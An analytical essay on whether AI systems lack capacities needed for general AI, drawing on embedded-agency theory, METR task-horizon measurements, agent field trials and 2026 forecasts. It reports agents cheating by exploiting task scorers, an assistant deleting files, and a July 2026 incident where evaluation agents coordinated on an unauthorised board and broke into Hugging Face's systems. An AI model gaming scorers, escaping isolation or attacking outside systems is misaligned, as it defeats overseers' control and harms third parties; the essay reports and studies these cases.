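An AI system can't justify trusting its successor's proofs on the grounds that it trusts its own reasoning. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved all its own proofs to be reliable could prove anything, including falsehoods. If the system instead trusts its successors without a reason, it can put off a job forever because it always expects tomorrow's version to do it. Researchers have partial solutions, but only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that stops when a result is good enough.

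A safeguard can also be lost when an agent builds its successor. One proposed safeguard is for the agent to choose at random among the best few per cent of a trusted set of actions. If its estimates of the actions' value are too high by at most 0.02 on average across the whole set, and it picks from the best 5%, it will overestimate the value of its chosen action by at most 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4 on average. But the agent has no particular reason to build the same restraint into its successor.

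An agent's parts can work against each other. A house-building system may assign the staircase to a component that considers only stairs, which then uses up wood needed for the roof. Engineers can correct a component they designed, but this is harder when a search produced the component, because it may have goals of its own. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproduction, but some people understood this and still used contraception.

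Testing can't eliminate the risk. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that must always print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. People who can't read the program can only run it and watch. But some programs print 1 for a very long time before printing 0, and the longest possible wait for that 0 grows with the length of the program faster than any computable function. Developers can partly inspect trained networks, so their position is better than this worst case.

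### Do these problems hold machines back?

Demski and Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), MIRI's afterword to their work, describes these problems as an intellectual puzzle. Demski and Garrabrant don't use them as a list of abilities AI systems must acquire before they can be general, which would lead a forecaster to expect a long wait. The afterword explicitly avoids the debate over whether AI needs particular conceptual advances, and in most cases it doesn't directly link a puzzle to a failure in a real system. Its stated worry is that developers will build powerful systems while still confused about what agency is. That worry makes sense only if they can build such systems without first resolving the confusion, and the afterword notes that evolution built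 human brains by brute-force search.

People take the $10 without solving the five-and-ten problem. They may choose correctly even if they hold absurd beliefs about the alternative, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5. A trained network doesn't have to search for proofs about its own program either. It can learn from millions of examples that people with more money can buy more.

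Commenters on *Embedded World-Models* disagree about how much an ideal theory helps people build anything. One compares it to the theory of data compression. There are eight strings of three bits and only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. People still compress photographs every day, because photographs contain regularities. Another points out that a chess program can't search the whole game but can play well by searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning. The opposing commenter replies that good players don't become good by approximating a rule such as "consult every possible player". If that is right, an ideal theory does little to help a developer choose between practical methods, and the developer loses little without one.

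People fail in these ways too, which is the best reply to the human example. Someone who is sure they would be turned down for a job never applies, so nothing corrects the belief. People leave unpleasant tasks to their future selves, who put them off again. Founders hand organisations to successors who lose sight of the purpose, and a department can pursue its own target in ways that harm the organisation.

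Trained systems have a version of the first failure. If all eight attempts at 17 × 24 in the first section's example had failed, every score would have equalled the average, and the model would have learned nothing. Training can't reward a method the model never tries, however good that method is. Developers can often avoid this by using easier problems or encouraging more varied attempts. Both are ordinary engineering and don't require a theory of choice.

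These human failures are a reason to doubt that general AI will be long delayed. General AI, as most forecasts define it, has to do roughly the work people do, and people do that work despite procrastinating and misjudging the options they reject. A machine equally prone to these failures could still qualify. The missing theory should therefore change a forecast very little by itself. A later date would be justified by evidence that trained systems fail much more often than people in situations where they have to predict themselves, and that further training doesn't help.

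The problem of trusting a successor could delay general AI in a different way. Developers might wait decades if they insisted on proof that a new system would keep its goals, because nobody knows how to prove this. They could avoid the wait by accepting tests and inspections instead, and an AI system that designs its own successor could also rely on tests. The length of any delay would depend on how much assurance developers and governments demand, which could change much faster than theorists can solve the problem.

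## Do current systems act on the world anyway?

The missing-capacity argument implies that an AI system without a stable goal, a causal model or a self-model should not be able to pursue a goal coherently for long, even if it answers short questions well. Developers' tests can check this prediction.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes how such a system might fail. A person in a conversation can ignore a model's wrong answers, but an agent's mistakes add up when it works alone. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent gets 98% of a cake right and still leaves a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge.

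If an agent does each step correctly 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 50-step recipe without error 36% of the time and a 200-step recipe less than 2% of the time. If it corrects nine in ten mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99.8%, and it will complete the 200-step recipe 67% of the time. Success at long tasks is therefore evidence that an agent either makes very few mistakes or can correct them.

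### Measuring the length of a task

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, produces the best-known measurements of this kind. It has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

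Suppose an agent completes half of the 16-hour tasks it attempts, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours, 2 to 1 at eight hours (67%) and 4 to 1 at four hours (80%). Its 50% horizon is therefore 16 hours, and its 80% horizon is four hours. These hours are the time a person would need for the task, and the agent may finish much sooner.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
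|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's January 2026 table. The values for GPT-3.5, o1 and Opus 4.6 are rounded and come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, in just under three years.

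The most recent values are very uncertain. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find the limit of an agent's ability, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. If a test has only five tasks longer than 16 hours and an agent completes four, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, which is why the value for Mythos Preview is a lower bound.

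The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR (2026) revised its tasks and software in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The same analysis found that METR may still be overestimating the best models, because the human times are uncertain. One method suggested a further reduction of about 30%, with a possible range of 0% to 60%. A 60% reduction would cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just under five, which is still about 80 times GPT-4's.

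The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always reflect the same improvement in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AI systems, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in the table may overstate how much the models improved, but this doesn't apply to the growth since GPT-5.

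Cheating creates a further difficulty, because a program scores the tasks and an agent can sometimes pass by exploiting the program instead of doing the work. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if those attempts are left out. In June 2026, METR gave three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not regard the figures as robust.

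In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

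These results count strongly against the prediction that AI systems cannot pursue a goal coherently for long, at least when somebody has stated the goal clearly. They are weaker evidence about ordinary work, which differs from METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists some differences that METR acknowledges: in METR's tasks, a program can score every result, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, and the goal may change.

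### Work that nobody designed as a test

OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their AI systems succeed at internal company tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from these data that the systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for failures caused by ambiguous requests and faulty tools. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview had the same success rate at a task length of four hours.

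Naam estimates that the task lengths projected from METR's results are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, whereas a specialist who knows the project may work up to ten times faster. A job that takes METR's programmer 160 minutes might therefore count as 16 minutes inside OpenAI. A tenfold difference would still leave the projections three to four times too long. Messy instructions and surroundings could explain much of the rest, although employees may also give AI systems a different mix of tasks from METR's.

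Results are similarly modest on OSWorld 2.0, which tests agents on tasks in ordinary computer programs. In June 2026, the best system fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Full completion is a demanding standard, since an agent that gets one field wrong on a ten-field form has not met it. But an employer would often apply the same standard, because somebody would have to find the wrong field before using the form.

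An AI system's mistakes do more harm when it has access to a person's accounts. In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, Mumford (2026) discusses OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can answer emails and arrange meetings with little or no supervision. Most of its actions were helpful, but it sometimes deleted important files or replied in the wrong tone. Mumford, a mathematician who has worked on computer vision, concludes that even routine office work requires a lot of background knowledge.

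Anthropic tested a longer job in 2025 by having Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. In what Mumford describes as a prank, an employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Claude took the request as a sign of wider demand, bought many more cubes and lost money on them. The shop made a loss overall in this first phase, which lasted about a month.

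In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better records of its customers and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, although employees could still talk the agent into bad deals. The improvement came partly from procedures that people had written, which might also help an inexperienced shop manager.

Claude remembered that it was running a shop, but it misjudged what customers wanted and gave too much weight to the person it was talking to. A record of its instructions would not have corrected either mistake. Constantin's 2023 argument was about whether a machine could keep a goal, but the shop's problems were closer to Mumford's concern that an agent needs to understand the people around it. Mumford notes that children begin to recognise other people's beliefs and desires at about four or five, and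 do not plan as adults do until adolescence.

### Research without a supervisor

AI research needs judgement as well as engineering, and an agent can do the engineering well without having the judgement. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers often reject one another's work too. But the agents carried both projects through to a result, so a lack of persistence does not explain the rejections.

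METR compared AI agents with people more precisely on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 successive improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each 1% increase in speed took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

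Six AI models then started from an already fast version, each with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4%. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random variation. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a person do equally well; below it, the agent is cheaper. Estimates for the six models ranged from $0 to $3,300.

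The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original. This fits Benson-Tilsen's view that language models mostly reuse existing concepts. METR stresses, however, that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. People had also found 77 improvements before the agents' starting version, so the easiest ones were probably gone.

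For its November update, METR tested judgement more directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be partly because reinforcement learning depends on quick scoring, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

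Agents that are poor at choosing a research direction can still speed up research if people choose it. According to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. People still controlled the research and mainly used the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

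Outsiders cannot check much of this. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying the evidence could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports critics' concern that METR depends on Anthropic for access. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than one that other researchers could repeat, and it concerns people working with AI systems more than agents working alone.

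### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

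METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents behaved somewhat like the household robot that photographs a tidy room to earn a high rating. The evaluation rewarded a score, and many agents focused on how that score was produced. The resemblance is only partial, because METR distinguished learning how the scorer worked from stealing answers. METR's account of the agents' motives also has to be tentative, since models sometimes invent reasons for what they have done.

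The attack lasted about three days, but this doesn't show that any single agent kept the same aim throughout. An agent that started late could read the board and take over work that others had begun, much as newer models continued GPT-4o mini's trading after its goal had drifted. The group's persistence may therefore have depended more on its shared record than on a stable goal inside each agent, though the effect on Hugging Face was the same either way.

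This is a serious problem for the argument that systems are harmless because they lack certain capacities. Constantin was reassured in 2023 because she thought machines with goals of their own were more than ten years away. These agents may have had no goals of their own in her sense, but they still coordinated an attack on a real company for reasons their developer had not intended. The incident is poor evidence of general ability, however, because an agent breaking into computer systems can quickly find out whether an attempt has worked.

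### The physical world

All of these agents worked through computers. In 2024, Constantin still maintained that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. She argued that papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much for an AI system to use them to invent something that works the first time.

Constantin had also expected companies not to bother with AI-trained industrial robots, because training in the real world was expensive and robots following fixed instructions were cheaper. She changed her mind when investors put $675 million into Figure AI and reportedly almost $300 million into Skild, two companies developing AI-trained robots. The funding showed that people would try to build these robots, though it didn't show that they would succeed.

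In May 2026, Mumford still considered a toddler far better than any robot at moving around a crowded room and handling everything in it. Factory robots mostly avoid the problem by repeating motions a programmer specified. He doubts that hand-written programs or the methods behind language models suit this skill, and thinks an approach from LeCun's team is more promising.

That approach trains two networks. An encoder turns each camera image into a short list of numbers that should describe only what matters for movement, such as the position of a cup. A predictor uses this list and an action to predict the list for the next image. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual lists. Given a picture of the desired result, the robot can then search for actions predicted to produce it.

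This design gives a robot a world model without requiring it to predict every pixel. Training has to prevent the encoder from giving every image the same list, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Mumford thinks the approach might teach robots what children learn by the age of two, but is unsure whether it would work in social situations.

Robots also gather experience slowly. A robot that tries to pick up an object every ten seconds makes 8,640 attempts a day and needs almost four months without a break to make a million. A software agent can run a million short tests much faster on rented computers. Companies can use more robots, share data between them and practise in simulation, but they have to pay for the machines and repair them. These limits support Constantin's claim and are a reason to expect physical skills to come later than office skills.

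An AI system doesn't always need its own body to learn from the physical world, because people can do the experiments and report the results. Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Reuters, September 2026). *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The case supports Constantin on where the knowledge came from, but it also suggests that an AI system can contribute to laboratory science without doing the experiments itself.

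People disagree about how much this slows a fast-thinking machine. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* includes a discussion about why people sleep, in which one speaker argues that a machine would have little advantage over a person with a computer. It could generate hypotheses quickly but would still have to recruit participants and build equipment. Another speaker accepts the physical limit but points out that people still do most creative thinking at human speed. The blog's author sides mostly with the second speaker, because a system that had read every book could think productively for a long time before it needed a new experiment. This argument is more plausible for mathematics than for medicine, where a thousand good hypotheses may all need testing on patients.

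### Imitating an agent

Some critics would accept this evidence and still deny that these systems are agents. Barandiaran and Almendros, who like Jaeger take the living cell as their model, argue that an agent must produce and maintain itself, have its own norms that follow from what keeps it alive, and be the source of its actions.

In their view, a language model fails the first two conditions because people maintain it and set its training goal. It partly fails the third because it acts only in response to a prompt. Tools, notes and plans bring it closer to meeting the third, because its own output then shapes what it does next, but they don't give it an identity or norms.

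The blog The Deep Dish adds an account of why having something at stake might lead to action. A body predicts that its blood pressure will stay within a certain range. When the pressure rises too high, the body relaxes its blood vessels until the prediction is correct again. The blog argues that a language model has no such variable to keep within a range, so it has no reason to act to make its predictions come true.

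A reader, Ali Afroz, replied that people who worry about AI care about what a system does, so it makes no difference whether the system has goals or only behaves as if it had them. The author answered that calling something "not fundamentally impossible" is a poor reason to expect it, since the pieces of a smashed coffee cup could in principle also fuse back together. That is a fair reply to a bare claim of possibility, but the comparison is weak because the author acknowledges that agents have been improving at METR's messier tasks, and broken cups show no similar progress towards repair.

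Afroz's reply is right for most forecasts of effects. An employer deciding whether to replace an accountant needs to know how often the system makes mistakes, and Hugging Face suffered a break-in whether or not the agents had anything at stake. Barandiaran and Almendros allow for this conclusion. Their three conditions concern what the systems are, and they consider whether language models can operate as if they were agents an open empirical question.

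The objection affects a forecast only if it predicts a difference in behaviour. One such prediction is that a system with nothing at stake will not notice its own failures. Barandiaran and Almendros write that ChatGPT does not realise it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it. Later agents have weakened that claim because they can run tests, read the error messages and revise their work. GPT-6 Astra did this when it checked its predictions in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Failures are much harder to notice when no test reveals them, as with the rejected research projects and the tungsten cubes. But a lack of feedback explains those failures at least as well as having nothing at stake does, and developers can work on feedback without building a system that fears for its existence.

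Constantin predicts that an AI system without the special goal-seeking quality of mammals could not robustly protect itself. Another commenter on The Deep Dish replied that an agent needs no survival instinct to protect itself, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if it continues to exist. The author accepts that logic for agents but denies that language models will become agents.

This dispute matters for forecasts of AI systems that survive against people's wishes, but hardly at all for forecasts of systems that do work such as a company's accounts. A system can do the accounts while people pay for its electricity, repair its computers and restart it when it stops. To survive against their wishes, it would have to secure those things itself. Success at software tasks and a three-day attack that ended in containment are little evidence that it could.

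## How should a missing capacity change a forecast?

A forecaster who thinks that present AI systems lack a capacity has to decide how many years to add to the forecast. The number depends on how likely it is that the capacity needs a new idea and not just more training, and on how long people will take to find that idea. Both estimates are guesses, but the forecaster can use simple arithmetic to see which assumptions matter most.

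### How many ideas are missing?

Suppose four capacities are in doubt: using several ontologies, learning cause and effect, keeping a goal stable and modelling oneself. A forecaster gives each a 50% chance of needing a new idea. If these chances are independent, the chance that no capacity needs a new idea is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If either all four need one or none does, it is 50%. The estimate for each capacity is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the assumption about how the capacities are linked.

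The truth probably lies in between, because one training process would have to produce all four capacities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that varied training develops most of what an agent needs. Each capacity has a 10% chance of needing a new idea if it does, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Each capacity still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that none of them needs a new idea is now about 33%.

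The link also affects how much a forecaster should learn from a success or a failure. If training produces one of the capacities, the chance that none of the four needs a new idea rises from 6% to 12.5% in the independent case, and from 33% to 66% in the linked one. If one capacity does need a new idea, the number of the other three we should expect to need one rises from 1.5 to about 2.5 in the linked case.

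A long list of missing capacities can make a forecast pessimistic by itself. If a forecaster lists ten independent capacities and gives each a 50% chance of needing a new idea, the chance that none needs one is about one in a thousand, even if the forecaster chose 50% only because they didn't know. With four independent capacities at 10% each, the chance that none needs one is 66%.

### How long does an idea take?

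In the simplest model of discovery, an undiscovered idea has the same chance of being found each year, however long people have already looked. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution. If the average wait is 10 years, the chance of finding the idea within five years is 1 − e^(−5/10), or 39%.

Suppose general AI needs two such ideas and researchers look for both at once. On average, they find the first after five years, because either one can come first, and the second 10 years later, for a total of 15 years. The chance of having both within five years is 0.39 × 0.39, or about 15%. The table also shows what happens if researchers make discoveries three times as fast, or can't start looking for the second idea until they have the first.

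| Ideas needed | Average wait | Chance within 5 years | Average wait at triple the rate | Chance within 5 years at triple the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 years | 39% | 3.3 years | 78% |
| Two, sought in parallel | 15 years | 15% | 5 years | 60% |
| Two, one after the other | 20 years | 9% | 6.7 years | 44% |

Removing one of the two ideas from the list would raise the chance from 15% to 39%, but tripling the rate of discovery would raise it more. People who argue about whether a capacity is missing may therefore be arguing about something that matters less to the forecast than the rate of discovery.

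The two estimates together show how far a forecast should move. Suppose a forecaster would put the chance of general AI within five years at 60% if no ideas were missing, but thinks there is a 50% chance that two are. At the ordinary rate, with a 15% chance of finding both ideas within five years, the forecast falls to 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 60% × 15%, or about 35%. At triple the rate, it falls to 48%. If the forecaster were certain that both ideas were missing, the forecast would be 9% at the ordinary rate and 36% at triple the rate. These figures assume that developers can use an idea as soon as somebody has it, and that the rest of the work continues in the meantime.

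### Money for unusual approaches

Constantin changed her mind mainly about the rate of discovery. She had assumed that departing from the usual way of doing AI would ruin a researcher's career and that nobody would fund it. By 2024 she had seen that Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, had co-founded a company to build AGI, and that the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li had started one to work on spatial reasoning.

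She says her mistake was to reason from how individuals behave. She had seen many valuable technologies stall, including nuclear power and gene therapy, and concluded that people are too conformist and lazy to do something merely because it makes sense. But when the group that builds the most powerful technology stands to make an enormous amount of money, groups that work effectively tend to win, even if most people in the field are conformist. She now expects anyone with a halfway credible plan for a better approach to get the chance to test it. She had also assumed that people perceptive enough to see what scaling leaves out would refuse to build a superintelligence, but she later met some who wanted to build one.

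This is a good reason to expect a higher rate, but it doesn't show how much higher. Suppose there are 100 plausible approaches, one of them works, and a team needs a year to test each. A single team will take about 50 years on average. Ten teams that divide the list will take about five, but ten teams that all test the same approaches in the same order will still take about 50. Money also can't buy an idea that nobody has had, so it helps most if researchers already have the right proposal and lack only the computers and staff to test it.

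### Waiting for the next paradigm

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that a missing idea is a poor reason to expect a long wait for general AI. He thinks general AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually think the field went wrong at the transformer, so he concludes that the missing advance would be about as big as the transformer or, at most, deep learning itself.

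Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so he expects another advance of that size in about nine years. He expects one the size of modern deep learning, which was then 16 years old, in about 16 years. He also gives a 25% chance of the smaller advance within three years and of the larger within five. These figures follow from a common form of the rule, in which the chance of an advance in the next *t* years, after *a* years without one, is *t*/(*a* + *t*). For the smaller advance, 3/(9 + 3) is 25%.

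The same formula gives a 75% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within 27 years and a 90% chance within 81. An exponential distribution with the same median of nine years would reach 90% in about 30 years. Lindy's Law supports Alexander's claim that general AI could come soon, but it also makes a very long wait more likely than the exponential distribution does.

He adds two reasons why needing a new idea might cause little delay, even if developers have to search for it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which would go faster now that the computers exist. He also thinks companies will ignore new approaches while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and progress to continue. On this view, the best forecast is to extrapolate present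 trends even if language models can't reach general AI.

One weakness is the choice of interval. In Alexander's list of landmarks, 43 years separate the multilayer network of 1967 from modern deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1976 would have given even odds of the next landmark by 1985. Alexander could answer that the field was tiny then. He argues that fields usually gain researchers as discoveries get harder, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them unusually fast. But if growth in a field mostly makes up for increasing difficulty, much of the new money will only keep the rate of discovery from falling.

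The best reply is that Alexander estimates when an advance as big as the transformer will come, and such an advance might not supply the missing capacity. A new design might make models ten times cheaper to train without making them any better at noticing that a goal no longer fits the situation. If only one in three advances that big supplied the capacity, his 25% chance of an advance within three years would imply about an 8% chance of gaining the capacity in that time.

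Alexander's plan for a sudden halt also depends on companies noticing it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives an example of why they might not. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations, which implied that there were waves nobody had detected. Those waves later made radio possible. A system trained on the measurements of the day might have predicted them perfectly without ever discovering the waves. Its scores would have kept rising, so its developers would have seen no reason to look for a different method. If companies wait for scaling to fail before they look elsewhere, as Alexander expects, this kind of weakness could last a long time.

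### AI that looks for the ideas

AI could itself speed up discovery. The main evidence is METR's estimate, described in the previous section, that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

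If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. At that rate, the wait for two ideas sought in parallel falls from 15 years to just under nine, and the chance of finding both within five years rises from 15% to 33%. This assumes that AI speeds up the search for new ideas as much as it speeds up gains in benchmark scores, which Benson-Tilsen doubts.

Some signs suggest that he may be right. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 55% unchanged, the company would work 1.7 times as fast overall, and speeding up the first part further could not take it past about 1.8. But the polls may be wrong. METR considered them very weak evidence, and it had already seen developers misjudge their own speed.

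In a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefited most tended to drop out of the trial. Even so, the gap between these estimates and a twelvefold gain is a reason not to take self-reports at face value.

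The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The case for acceleration also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

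METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident in this. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. For a forecast that depends on missing ideas, this limit matters more than the overall speed-up. AI still helps if faster experiments lead people to ideas sooner, as Demski argues, but nobody has measured that effect separately.

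### How earlier claims turned out

Several claims about missing capacities have proved wrong. Theorists who thought that fluent language required innate rules did not expect a network trained from scratch to produce it. Constantin suspected in 2017 that networks learn only clusters of similar data, but studies of their internals have since contradicted this. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses Pinker, a psychologist, of wrongly finding further gains in intelligence implausible at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019. Alexander was writing to win an argument, so his account is hardly neutral.

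Other claims were right about the method's limits but a poor guide to how long those limits would last. Chollet's grid puzzles of 2019 exposed a weakness in models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, but by 2024 developers had begun training models to reason, and those models made rapid progress on the puzzles. Marcus was partly right in 2018 that deep learning would need additions, although explicit symbols have not played the large role he wanted.

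Sceptics have also been right about exaggerated claims of success. In October 2025, Marcus described how Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had publicly and rightly corrected an OpenAI researcher's inflated claims about AI and mathematics. Marcus took this as further evidence that the current approach was nowhere near AGI. But the correction was a poor basis for a forecast, because a year later OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts, many with proofs that software could check.

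Some claims still hold. Robots remain far less capable than toddlers in a crowded room, and no AI system has clearly produced a deep concept that specialists then used in their own work.

This record is biased against the sceptics, so it doesn't give a fair success rate for their claims. A claim that machines can't do something is settled only when a machine does it, and a correct claim stays open. Counting only settled cases would therefore make almost any claim of this kind look foolish. The cases do support the narrower conclusion that a real weakness in one method has sometimes lasted only about five years, because developers changed the method.

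### Forecasts made in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes the earliest of the well-known forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it entirely for research than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also forecast a system that could automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

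Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, forecasts two kinds of general AI. For the weaker kind, one system must pass tests that include a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger kind must also assemble a complicated model car, so that forecast depends on robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), used a more demanding standard for office work, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander uses a less demanding standard, requiring an AI to be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

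| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
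| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |

The last two rows assume that AGI will exist before 2100. The panel's median chance of that was 80%, so someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%. The institute commented in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

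Different definitions explain only some of the spread in forecasts. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 even if a machine that can do every office job is still a long way off. But a forecast that all white-collar work will be automated before 2028 is much harder to reconcile with the panel's median of 2050, because the two use fairly similar standards.

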